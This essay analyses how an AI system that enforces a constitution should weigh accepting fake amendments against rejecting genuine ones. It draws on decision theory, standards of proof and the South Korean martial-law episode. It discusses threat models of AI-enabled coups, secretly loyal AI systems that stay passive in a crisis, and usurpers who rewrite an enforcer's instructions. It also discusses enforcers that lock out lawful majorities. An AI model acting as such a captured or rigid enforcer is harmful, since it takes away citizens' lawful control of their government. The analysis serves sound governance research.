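# How an automated enforcer of a constitution should weigh false acceptance against false rejection of amendments

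## What the enforcer decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A constitution sets out who may govern a state, for how long and by what procedures, and almost every written constitution includes a procedure for amending itself. At present, people apply these rules, and judges, officials, soldiers and election clerks sometimes have to work out whether an announced amendment has really become law. An automated enforcer is an AI system that would take over that job. It would apply constitutional rules, for instance by controlling whose orders a state's automated agencies obey, and would act on an amendment only if it judged that the country had lawfully adopted it.

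An automated enforcer can be wrong in two ways. If it demands too little proof, a usurper (a person or group that tries to change the constitution without the required authority) can rewrite the rules with a fake amendment. Demanding too much proof takes away a real majority's power to change its own constitution. No state runs an enforcer of this kind, so the evidence has to come from decision theory, constitutional law, petition checking, blockchain governance and tests of current AI systems, each of which applies only in part.

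### Why give the job to AI

People who seize power illegally need helpers, who can refuse. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, Davidson, of the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, says that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of one another. Robots that replaced them would not necessarily share that loyalty, and he thinks current law might permit a robot army that just follows the commander in chief. A state that automates its army and civil service must therefore choose what the machines obey, and the law is the natural candidate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that governments could require AI that follows the law rather than just instructions or, more minimally, AI that will not help undermine the constitutional order. Forethought concedes that the second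 is hard to assess.

The other attraction is durability. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that keep to chosen rules for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To support their claim, they have to show that the rules would survive, the institution would keep following them, and nobody could overthrow it.

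They point out that a rule's words can survive in writing, but writing doesn't preserve what its authors would have thought about a case they never imagined. A stored AI mind that had learned the rule's purpose and edge cases could supply that, and error-correcting codes and scattered backups would protect the stored copy. AI systems would also help the institution act faithfully, because they would do all its work and leave no human staff to bend it to their own desires. For an unfamiliar case, the institution could start up a completely reset copy that had had no chance to drift from the original values. Some coups succeed because a regime's own soldiers launch them or stand aside, so replacing soldiers with automated forces would make overthrow harder. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival.

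The authors call the first and last of these arguments solid. They are less sure of the middle one, because nobody has yet worked out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They argue for feasibility and discuss likelihood only briefly. The argument still matters for a constitution even if one discounts it heavily, because enforcing a term limit for fifty years against every president who disliked it would require neither trillions of years of stability nor world dominance.

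Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that disagreeing factions could jointly design AI that embodies their compromise and give it the power to enforce the terms. This would solve a commitment problem that now makes many bargains impossible. A constitution is roughly that sort of compromise. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the challenges that very fast AI progress could bring, warns that agreements enforced by machines could persist indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them.

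The lock-in paper therefore describes it as plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection", and does not recommend total rigidity.

Error correction treats any change to the stored text as damage and undoes it, but an amendment is a change the system should keep. The system can't tell from the new wording whether two thirds of an assembly voted for it or an intruder typed it in, so it needs evidence of what happened in the outside world. A digital signature helps, but it proves only that somebody had the key. Even when a rule is perfectly preserved, then, the machine must still judge whether the rule has been validly amended. The more securely the designers block other ways of changing the rules, the more a usurper gains from faking an amendment.

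### A president, a term limit and a certificate

Suppose a republic's constitution limits presidents to two terms. Its tax office, payment systems, police dispatch and much of its army run on AI, under an enforcer that determines whose orders count. The sitting president's second term ends at noon on a fixed day, and from then on the agencies stop obeying the president. Shortly before noon, the enforcer receives a certificate bearing the seal of the assembly's clerk, stating that two thirds of the assembly and a majority of the voters have repealed the limit. Nothing else bars a third term, so the president's right to command depends only on the certificate.

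| | The republic lawfully repealed the limit | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer accepts** | Correct acceptance: the agencies obey a lawful president | False acceptance: the agencies obey a usurper |
| **Enforcer rejects** | False rejection: the agencies disobey a lawful president | Correct rejection: the presidency ends on time |

A false acceptance occurs when the enforcer applies an amendment that the country did not lawfully adopt. Its rate among fake amendments is α. A false rejection occurs when the enforcer refuses an amendment that the country did lawfully adopt, and its rate among genuine amendments is β. Because α is measured only over fakes, an enforcer that accepts one fake in twenty has an α of 0.05 whether it sees ten genuine amendments or a thousand. Rejecting every amendment makes α 0 but β 1, and accepting every amendment does the reverse, so an enforcer has to be judged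 on both rates together.

A single false rejection need not be a disaster, because the assembly can vote again and keep better records. Lockout is worse, because it is a lasting state in which a lawful majority cannot get the enforcer to accept any amendment. Suppose the enforcer recognises only certificates under the clerk's seal, and a fire destroys the seal. The assembly could vote unanimously for a new way to certify amendments, but the enforcer would reject that change too, because it is itself an amendment and needs a certificate under the lost seal.

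The words "lawfully adopted" involve three separate questions. Did the prescribed procedure take place, with the votes and counts that the certificate reports? Did members vote freely, or were there soldiers in the chamber? Does the power to amend cover this change, given that some constitutions don't allow any majority to change certain provisions?

Courts already treat such questions separately. In April 2025 South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office for having declared martial law the previous December. The court found that the declaration met neither the procedural nor the substantive requirements (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Judging by Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the ruling, the evidence on the two points was quite different. On procedure, the judges considered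 that the cabinet meeting was short, that ministers had no opportunity to give their opinions, and that they did not countersign the proclamation afterwards. On substance, they asked whether a war or a comparable emergency existed. They dealt separately with coercion, since Yoon had ordered troops to drag lawmakers out before enough of them had gathered for a vote. Declaring martial law uses an existing power and does not change the constitution's text, so the case offers a way to divide the enforcer's question but no guidance on how strict to be.

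Whichever of the three questions is in doubt, the enforcer must decide how sure it needs to be. The amendment is lawful only if all three answers are yes, so the enforcer has to consider how likely they are to all be yes together. If it is 95 percent sure of each and the doubts are independent, it is only about 86 percent sure that the amendment is lawful (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). The figure is higher if the answers tend to be wrong together, as they might when the only people who would coerce the vote are also the only people who would forge the count, but it cannot exceed 95 percent. Whether 86 percent is enough depends on how harmful it would be to accept an unlawful amendment or reject a lawful one.

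### Too much stability

In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that countries can be too stable and that AI might follow the law too closely. He worries partly about vague laws. He says, not very seriously, that he is only 90 percent sure the United States Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution provides for an army and a navy and its drafters did not think about an air force. He also worries about losing the benefits of some lawbreaking. The United States exists because part of the British state broke away, which he assumes was illegal, and he asks how many healthy breaks of that kind a law-abiding automated state would prevent.

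Davidson had thought that if a country locked in today's laws in a sensible, nuanced way, it would keep enough flexibility to change them collectively. He now concedes that even a nuanced version might lock in too much in practice. He asks what an automated army would do if California illegally declared independence with the support of all its own systems and most of the rest of the country. Once a state has automated its government and military, Davidson argues, it has built in an answer, even if nobody deliberately chose it. Today no answer is fixed in advance, and a power struggle would decide the outcome, partly at random. He suggests a few better principles, such as having the AI predict how judges acting in good faith would rule, but doesn't settle on any of them.

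Part of Filan's worry falls outside the table. If California leaves illegally and the enforcer refuses to go along, the enforcer has made neither error, because nobody lawfully adopted anything. The fault, if there is one, lies in the law. β measures only the lawful changes an enforcer blocks, so a country could have an enforcer with a β of zero and still be far too rigid. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes one way this could happen. AI that detected and penalised even the smallest infraction could punish people who challenge a law before they could make their case in court or through other legal channels. The amendments those people might have won would never reach the enforcer, so they would not appear in either error rate.

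Davidson's point about the built-in answer does apply directly to the term-limit case, because at noon the agencies will either follow the president's orders or not.

### Doing nothing, and who can afford to

An enforcer that does nothing until its doubt clears is rejecting the amendment for as long as it waits. In the example, the old text stays in force, so the term ends at noon and the agencies stop obeying, as in the bottom row of the table. If the repeal was genuine, this is a false rejection, and the effect on voters is the same even if the enforcer was only unsure.

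Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a very conservative institution that picks a suboptimal but non-catastrophic resolution when it cannot safely think through a dilemma. This works when the designers know beforehand which resolution is non-catastrophic, but in a dispute over who governs, either resolution could be catastrophic.

"Nothing" is also ambiguous. A designer might mean that the enforcer ignores the certificate, so that the agencies drop the president on schedule, or that it leaves the agencies alone, so that they keep obeying whoever gave the orders yesterday, which amounts to accepting the amendment. Davidson describes a related danger elsewhere in the AXRP interview, where a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of the AI systems if the other 90 percent "defer to inaction" in a chaotic constitutional crisis. An enforcer that acts on an amendment only when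 it judges the amendment lawful has settled the ambiguity in favour of rejection, but it may still have to act to enforce that rejection.

Human enforcers have more leeway, because there are many of them and each can hesitate. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly could demand its end only if enough members got into the building. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) records what individual officers did. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the army's helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. His refusals delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out but told his troops to wait on the far side of the bridge. One army corps sent nobody after its legal director called the order illegal, but other corps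 sent troops. The assembly called for an end to martial law at 01:02.

Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, sent troops to parliament but then defied the order to drag the lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). In remarks that appear in NPR's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024), he said he knew that this would count as insubordination, and he did not pass the order on.

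The Constitutional Court later credited the assembly's quick vote to public resistance and to the "passive execution of duties by the military and police", in Korea Pro's translation. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* compares this with 1952, when a president ignored the assembly's resolution to lift martial law. The assembly had the authority to demand an end to martial law both times, but the effect of that demand depended on the people who had to act on it.

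None of these officers had to settle the whole constitutional question. Some refused, some stalled, and some carried out half of an order. Together they delayed long enough for the body with the authority to decide. A single enforcer in charge of every agency would give one answer everywhere at once. Forethought cites the Korean commanders for this reason, and warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

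The hesitation happened on one night in one country, in response to orders rather than an amendment, and several units still deployed. The same delays would have obstructed a lawful order just as effectively. Won admires these officers but grants that people low in a chain of command should not normally question their orders. Hesitating also did not keep everyone safe. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists Kwak, who got nine years, among five former commanders whom a Seoul court sentenced that September. An officer in his position risks punishment for insubordination if he wrongly refuses and for insurrection if he wrongly obeys, and he has to weigh those risks on the spot. An automated enforcer faces neither punishment, so its designers have to weigh the two errors in advance and write the result into its rules.

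## How much proof to demand

Suppose the enforcer has examined the president's certificate, along with whatever records came with it, and puts the probability that the amendment is genuine at p. Let C_A be the harm done by one false acceptance and C_R the harm done by one false rejection, on a common scale, and let a correct decision cost nothing. Accepting does harm only if the amendment is fake, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C_A. Rejecting does harm only if the amendment is genuine, so its expected harm is p × C_R. Accepting is therefore the better choice when p × C_R is larger than (1 − p) × C_A, which rearranges to:

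p > C_A / (C_A + C_R)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, which depends only on how harmful a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent, and an enforcer that is 86 percent sure of the repeal should reject it. At 86 percent, it should accept the repeal only if a false acceptance is less than about six times as harmful as a false rejection. The 20 is an illustration, since the real ratio depends on how much damage each error does and whether anyone can undo it.

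This is a standard result about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes, and *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives it in the same form. Lawyers have been slower to accept that the threshold should depend on how much harm each error does. In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, Page (1983) imagines a nausea drug that may cause birth defects. If it does, drugs like it will do $1 billion of harm. Apart from that harm, their net benefit is $300 million. Society is better off without them once the probability of harm passes 30 percent, but a civil court would normally wait until it passed 50 percent. Page thinks courts go wrong by counting only the money that moves between the two parties, which makes the errors look equal, and ignoring everyone else the precedent will affect. An enforcer would make the same mistake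 if it compared only what the president and the president's rivals stood to lose.

### From evidence to a probability

To estimate p, the enforcer starts with a prior, the probability that a claimed amendment is genuine before anyone looks at its evidence. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much the evidence should change that probability.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A prior of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 that the amendment is genuine. Suppose that 90 percent of genuine amendments would come with evidence like this, and only 9 percent of fakes would. The likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10, so the evidence is ten times as probable if the amendment is genuine. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives 40 to 1, or about 98 percent. With a prior of 20 percent, the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. If the threshold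 is 95 percent, an enforcer with the higher prior would accept the certificate and one with the lower prior would reject it.

Putting the two steps together gives a rule about the evidence alone. The enforcer should accept when

likelihood ratio > (C_A / C_R) × (prior odds that the amendment is fake)

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives this rule for decisions judged by their effect on future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear plant or approving a drug. He warns against judging evidence by how common it is. Evidence that turns up in only 1 percent of true cases is still strong if it turns up in 0.1 percent of false ones, because it is ten times as likely in a true case. So if one in a hundred genuine certificates has a handwritten correction, and one in a thousand fakes does, the correction should count in the amendment's favour.

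### What a stricter standard does to the two error rates

α and β depend on how evidence varies from case to case. In a simple model, each claimed amendment gets a single score for the strength of its evidence. The scores of fakes follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of genuine amendments follow one of the same width with a higher centre. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the separation, d′. At a separation of 3, the average genuine amendment outscores about 99.9 percent of fakes, but the curves still overlap. Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, draws much the same picture for libel trials, with one curve for true statements and one for false ones, ranked by how true they appear in court.

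In this model, requiring a likelihood ratio of k is the same as requiring a score above d′/2 + ln(k)/d′. Fakes above that cutoff are false acceptances, and genuine amendments below it are false rejections. The cost ratio is 20 throughout the table.

| Prior that the amendment is genuine | Separation | Required likelihood ratio | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 2.1% | 17% |
| 20% | 3 | 80 | 0.15% | 48% |
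| 20% | 5 | 80 | 0.04% | 5% |

When the prior falls from 80 to 20 percent, the enforcer requires evidence 16 times as strong. It then accepts about one fake in 650 instead of one in 48, but rejects nearly half of all genuine amendments. Even so, this cutoff minimizes expected harm given those costs, that prior and that evidence.

Raising the separation between the two curves to 5 reduces both error rates. Better evidence increases the separation, while a stricter standard only moves the cutoff, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In the example, better evidence might be a public roll call and separate counts from each district, rather than a seal alone.

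### What courts ask for

Courts have long made this trade-off, mostly without numbers. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote for the United States Supreme Court that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. He described three standards. The usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, and the parties share the risk about equally. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost all the risk on the state. Courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation.

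Kaplow turns the standards into multipliers on the likelihood ratio. The multiplier is 1 for preponderance, 3 for clear and convincing evidence if that means 75 percent, and 9 or 19 for reasonable doubt if that means 90 or 95 percent. The table shows how each standard would affect an enforcer with a separation of 3 and a prior of 50 percent, if the people claiming the amendment had to meet it.

| Standard | Probability required | Multiplier | α | β |
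|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 50% | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3 | 3.1% | 13% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 9 | 1.3% | 22% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, stricter reading | 95% | 19 | 0.7% | 30% |

A cost ratio of 20 therefore roughly corresponds to the stricter reading of reasonable doubt. Kaplow objects that all of these standards fix a probability regardless of how much harm the errors do, so they are right only where the multiplier happens to match the cost ratio.

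The percentages are conventions, and people disagree about them. In a 1969 survey that Radford cites, judges put reasonable doubt at 89 percent on average and preponderance at 61, well above the textbook figure. Few judges replied, and Radford thinks the survey had serious defects. Jurors may hardly distinguish the standards. In *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, Hazel describes an experiment in which Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors either the usual legal wording or a number (51, 71 or 91 percent). Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs, but the differences were statistically significant only when the jurors had the numbers. Hazel concludes that raising the standard of proof is the most used and least reliable of the courts' tools for dealing with unequal error costs. An automated enforcer could avoid this inconsistency by applying a 95 percent threshold exactly,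 but its decisions would still depend on how accurately it estimated the probability.

Some lawyers object to stating the standard of proof as a number. Radford reports Laurence Tribe's view that it may be immoral for a court to convict people while proclaiming that it might be wrong. Radford replies that courts convict some innocent people under every standard they use, and that nobody can minimise the harm from errors without admitting that they happen. The designers of an automated enforcer would have to specify a number anyway.

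In *Addington*, the Court also worried about something close to lockout. Texas wanted to commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court required more than a preponderance of the evidence but rejected the criminal standard. Burger wrote that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that it was seriously questionable whether a state could ever meet that standard, and many people who needed care would then go without it. If a standard is too high for the available evidence, it blocks every case, including those that should succeed.

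When voters have already approved an amendment, American courts have often required challengers to prove it unlawful. In 1974 Arkansas voters approved an amendment on state printing contracts, and challengers said that its ballot title had misled voters. In *Chaney v. Bryant* (1976), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the amendment under the general rule that a ratified amendment stands unless it is illegal beyond a reasonable doubt. If that standard means 90 percent certainty, the court accepts any amendment with more than a 10 percent chance of being lawful, as if a false rejection were nine times as harmful as a false acceptance. The illustrative enforcer instead treats a false acceptance as 20 times as harmful as a false rejection.

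The difference is justified because nobody in the Arkansas case doubted that the vote had taken place. At worst, a lenient court could forgive a badly worded ballot, while a strict one could cancel a real majority's decision over a formality. The opinion cites an old Kansas ruling that would not let a secretary of state thwart the voters by failing to publish a proposal properly, whether from ignorance or by design. But the Arkansas Supreme Court also presumed that the officials who ran the election had done their duty, whereas in the term-limit example the officials who run the election are the suspects.

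Courts are not lenient about everything. The Arkansas judges would still have struck down an amendment if the legislature had completely disregarded a constitutional requirement. The Hawaii Supreme Court found that a 2004 amendment bill violated the state constitution's rules on bill titles and on three readings in each house. *Virginia abortion amendment faces legal challenge, even if voters approve it* (DeLaura, 2026) reports that in October 2026 challengers were asking a Virginia appeals court to invalidate an amendment because, they argued, lawmakers had not followed the proper procedure before sending it to the voters. An enforcer could reasonably copy the Arkansas presumption for defects of form, but it would be reckless to presume that the vote itself took place.

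### Capping one error

This all assumes that someone can supply a cost ratio and a prior. Feng and colleagues say that assigning the costs can be "difficult or immoral", and that even experts usually can't provide them. They mention setting the cost ratio from how rare each class is, but this would be a bad idea for an enforcer because the ratio would exactly cancel the prior. The required likelihood ratio would then always be 1, and at a separation of 3 about one fake in fifteen would be accepted, however much harm it did. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, point out that this cutoff, where the curves cross, minimizes the sum of the two error rates. It is the best cutoff only for someone who thinks the two rates matter equally.

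The Neyman–Pearson rule, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, requires neither number. It caps one error rate and picks the test that makes the other as low as possible within that cap. The result is still a likelihood ratio test, but the cap determines the cutoff. Suppose a constitutional convention decides that the enforcer may accept at most one fake in a thousand. The lowest possible β is then about 54 percent at a separation of 3 and about 3 percent at a separation of 5.

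Capping the rate of false acceptances is the better method when people agree on how often they will tolerate that error but not on how bad it is. Delegates who cannot agree whether a usurpation is 20 or 200 times as bad as a blocked amendment might still settle on a cap of one in a thousand. The cap also holds when the mix of cases changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two bell curves at a separation of 2 and a 5 percent cap on misclassifying the first class. The Neyman–Pearson cutoff stays at 1.65 whatever the mix. A rule that minimises total errors moves its cutoff down to about 0.65 when the second class is twice as common as the first, and then misclassifies 25.7 percent of the first class. With a cap, a long run of genuine amendments would not make it easier to get a fake past the enforcer.

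Delegates who set a cap still have to judge the costs, though. At a separation of 3, a cap of one in a thousand requires a likelihood ratio of about 118. With a cost ratio of 20, that would be the right requirement only if about one claimed amendment in seven were genuine. If delegates believed that most claims were genuine, the cap would make the enforcer much stricter than they wanted. They would also have to decide which error to cap. A country that feared lockout more could cap β at 5 percent, but it would then have to accept an α of about 9 percent.

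Designers also cannot guarantee the cap just by testing the enforcer on past cases. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and chose, for each set, the lowest cutoff that kept the observed error rate at or below 5 percent. The true error rate was at or below 5 percent only about half the time. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, did no better. They propose scoring a fresh sample of known fakes, ranking the scores, and setting the cutoff high enough in the ranking that the chance of exceeding the cap is small.

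This takes a lot of fakes. The strictest cutoff available from a sample is the score of its highest-scoring fake, and with n fakes the chance that even this cutoff breaks the cap is (1 − α)ⁿ. If the sample is too small, no cutoff from it will do, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains. To be 95 percent sure that α is at most 0.1 percent, designers need 2,995 known fakes. Researchers usually ask for much less. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a default cap of 10 percent and accept a 10 percent chance of breaking it, which takes only 22 fakes. The guarantee also raises β, because it requires a higher cutoff. With exactly 2,995 fakes and a separation of 3, β would typically be about 69 percent, compared with 54 percent if the designers had known the curves exactly.

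### When the prior is a guess

No country has 2,995 known fake amendments to test an enforcer on. The United States has adopted only 27 genuine ones since 1789. Designers could stage fakes, but the guarantee would cover only fakes like those, and a real usurper would look for a method the testers had missed.

The bell curves are also a guess, and the smallest error rates depend on their tails, which nobody can check. Suppose one usurper in 200 controls the clerk's office and the district counts, and can produce exactly the evidence a genuine amendment would have. The enforcer will accept those fakes as often as it accepts genuine amendments. In the example with a separation of 5, this raises α from 0.04 percent to about 0.5 percent, and no stricter cutoff can tell the fakes from genuine amendments.

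Nobody can get a prior by counting either. Radford notes that probability can also mean how confident someone is, and a prior in this sense exists even for an event that has never happened. But confidence can be badly wrong, and setting the prior too low has severe results. Suppose the designers reason that only one claim in a thousand will be genuine, because anyone can send the enforcer a certificate and forging one takes almost no effort. With a cost ratio of 20, the enforcer then needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 20,000. At a separation of 3, it rejects 96 percent of genuine amendments.

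The problem can be worse, because evidence often has a maximum strength. Suppose the enforcer recognises only the clerk's seal as evidence. Every genuine certificate has the seal, and one usurper in a thousand obtains it. A sealed certificate then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the assembly can do nothing to raise it. If the prior is below about 2 percent, the required ratio is above 1,000 and the enforcer rejects everything. This is lockout, and as with the lost seal, no amendment can fix it, even though the assembly still has the seal and the software is working as its designers intended.

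An enforcer that learns from its own decisions could gradually come to reject more genuine amendments. Suppose it starts with a record of four genuine amendments and one fake, which gives the 80 percent prior and a false rejection rate, β, of 17 percent. It then wrongly rejects a genuine amendment and records it as a fake. The prior drops to 67 percent and β rises to 23 percent. After another such mistake, β is 28 percent. Each false rejection makes the next one more likely because the record makes fakes look more common than they are. If the enforcer learns at all, it should learn only from cases that somebody else has settled.

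Kaplow shows that when a rule is meant to influence what people do beforehand, the best cutoff depends on how many harmful acts a slightly stricter or looser rule would deter and how many good ones it would discourage, and not on the prior. Amendments are a mixed case. The enforcer decides who governs from noon onwards, so the prior matters, but its standard also affects who bothers to try. Kaplow says that mixed cases need both analyses together. For amendments, the deterrence analysis would be harder than guessing a prior, since it would need figures for how many usurpers and how many reformers a given standard puts off.

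Incentives are still a reason not to be too strict. In the model that Rizzolli and Saraceno use, convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty, because it reduces the reward for staying honest. Something similar could happen to a faction that might win a lawful vote but is tempted to fake one. Its incentive to act lawfully is the gap between the enforcer's chance of accepting a genuine amendment and its chance of accepting a fake. In the separation-3 examples, that gap is about 81 percentage points with the 80 percent prior and only about 51 with the 20 percent prior. A usurper with no hope of winning a vote would not care about the gap, so the argument applies to only some of the people the enforcer has to guard against.

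Hazel's account of civil law suggests that this uncertainty is not a reason to demand more proof. Courts sometimes raise the standard because reliable evidence is scarce, and he objects that scarce evidence makes a decision uncertain but doesn't make one error worse than the other. Not knowing the prior is the same sort of problem. Designers who don't know it could write a neutral 50 percent into the law, so that the required likelihood ratio equals the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of 20 and a separation of 3, α is about 0.6 percent and β is about 31 percent.

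A β of 31 percent still means many blocked amendments, and changing the prior only trades one kind of error for the other. Better evidence helps more, because it also makes a wrong prior less dangerous. With the disastrous prior of one in a thousand, raising the separation from 3 to 5 reduces β from 96 percent to about 30. The evidence has to become harder for usurpers to fake, since a sharper image of the same seal would leave its ceiling at 1,000.

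## What each error costs and whether it can be undone

No study supplies a real figure for the ratio of harm from false acceptance to harm from false rejection. One way to estimate it is to multiply the harm each error does in a year by the number of years before somebody corrects it. Suppose a year under a usurper is five times as bad as a year under a rule that the country has lawfully voted to change. If the usurper lasts eight years, and the assembly gets its amendment accepted after two, the ratio is (5 × 8) / (1 × 2), or 20. The table keeps the factor of five and changes only the durations.

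| Years a false acceptance lasts | Years a false rejection lasts | Cost ratio | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 2 | 125 | 99% |
| 8 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 85% |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 83% |

The 6.8 years is an average for a country where nine in ten false rejections last two years and one in ten becomes a 50-year lockout. That 10 percent chance of lockout cuts the ratio from 20 to about 6. An enforcer that was 86 percent sure of the president's repeal would be just sure enough to accept it.

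### Why false acceptance might be worse

If the enforcer wrongly accepts the repeal of the term limit, the president gets an unlawful third term, which might last only until the next election. But a usurper who can get one fake amendment past the enforcer could gain more by using it to make the president's signature enough to amend the constitution, or to replace the instructions the enforcer uses to test certificates. After that, the usurper would not need to forge anything, because every further change would pass the enforcer's tests. El Salvador's assembly followed this order by formal votes in 2025, loosening the amendment rule before abolishing presidential term limits.

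Automation would also help a usurper stay in power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little once AI did people's jobs, and that the new ruler could replace even the supporters who helped with the coup. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. So old age probably isn't the main cause of dictatorships ending, and automation would remove some of the other causes, such as mutinies. The same paper notes that a regime could make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to become more secure, so a usurper would not need a plan for the whole century at the start.

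A false acceptance would also make it harder for citizens to act together. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) argues that constitutions have no outside guarantor and depend on people being willing to defend them. Anyone who confronts a president alone will lose, so people hold back unless they expect others to join in. A written constitution helps because it defines what counts as a violation, so everybody can see when a president has committed one. If the official enforcer has just announced that an amendment is lawful, people who suspect it was forged will be less sure that others agree with them.

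The best reply is that countries often recover. Sweden's V-Dem Institute scores how democratic each country is each year. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues at the institute found 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 in which democracy declined and then soon recovered. These made up 52 percent of all episodes of decline, and the share was 73 percent over the last 30 years. About 90 percent of the recoveries brought democracy back to its old level or higher, so over the whole period a little under half of all declines ended in full recovery.

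These figures probably make a false acceptance look easier to reverse than it would be. They cover any substantial decline in democracy, and many stopped well short of a seizure of power. Most of the recoveries also relied on human cooperation. In Zambia in 2021, voters removed a president under whom democracy had declined, but this required officials to count the votes honestly and the security forces to accept the winner. If a usurper had rewritten the enforcer's instructions, the agencies would obey whoever the new text named. Foreign intervention, another route to recovery in the V-Dem data, would still be possible, but few people would want to rely on it.

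The reply is therefore fairly good for a fake amendment that changes an ordinary rule and leaves the next election intact. It is much weaker for a fake that changes the amendment rule or the enforcer, because the country would then have to defeat the system it built to protect its constitution.

### Why false rejection might be worse

A false rejection can leave a harmful rule in place for years. People have usually had ways around this. They could pressure the officials responsible, or officials could quietly stop applying the old rule. As a last resort, the country could replace its constitution.

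Countries often replace their constitutions. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton recorded the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They call a change an amendment if people followed the existing constitution's procedure, and a replacement if they did not. Of the 792 constitutions, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Half of all constitutions last no longer than 18 years. Constitutions in democracies last longer, 43 years on average, according to the constitutional scholar Richard Albert in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*.

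The United States Constitution counts as a replacement of the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, because its drafters ignored the amendment procedure in the Articles. An enforcer of the Articles would have had to reject it, and that rejection would not have counted as an error in β. An enforcer that controlled the army would prevent replacement, leaving amendment as the only way to make changes. A high β would then do much more damage than in a country that can replace its constitution.

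Elkins and colleagues also studied whether constitutions that are hard to amend last less time. They estimated how likely each constitution's amendment procedure made an amendment in a given year, holding other conditions at their average. They then included this estimate in a statistical model of constitutional survival, along with wars, coups, changes of regime, wealth and other factors. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. They attribute this difference to leaders being more likely to discard a constitution they cannot adapt legally.

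The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports on a later paper in which Ginsburg and Melton attribute the Norwegian constitution's 200-year life largely to how easy it is to change. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100 years.

The gap between 70 and 13 percent is an association and may not show what would happen if a country changed its rule. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, note that other scholars have severely criticised the methods in the team's 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which developed the same project. Two of the team, Ginsburg and Melton (2014), later questioned part of the project in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, arguing that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They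 define amendment culture as shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever the issue, and measure it by how often the country amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, features of the rule, such as the size of the majority it required, had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended. This raises doubts about the earlier result, which used the rule to estimate how easy each constitution was to amend.

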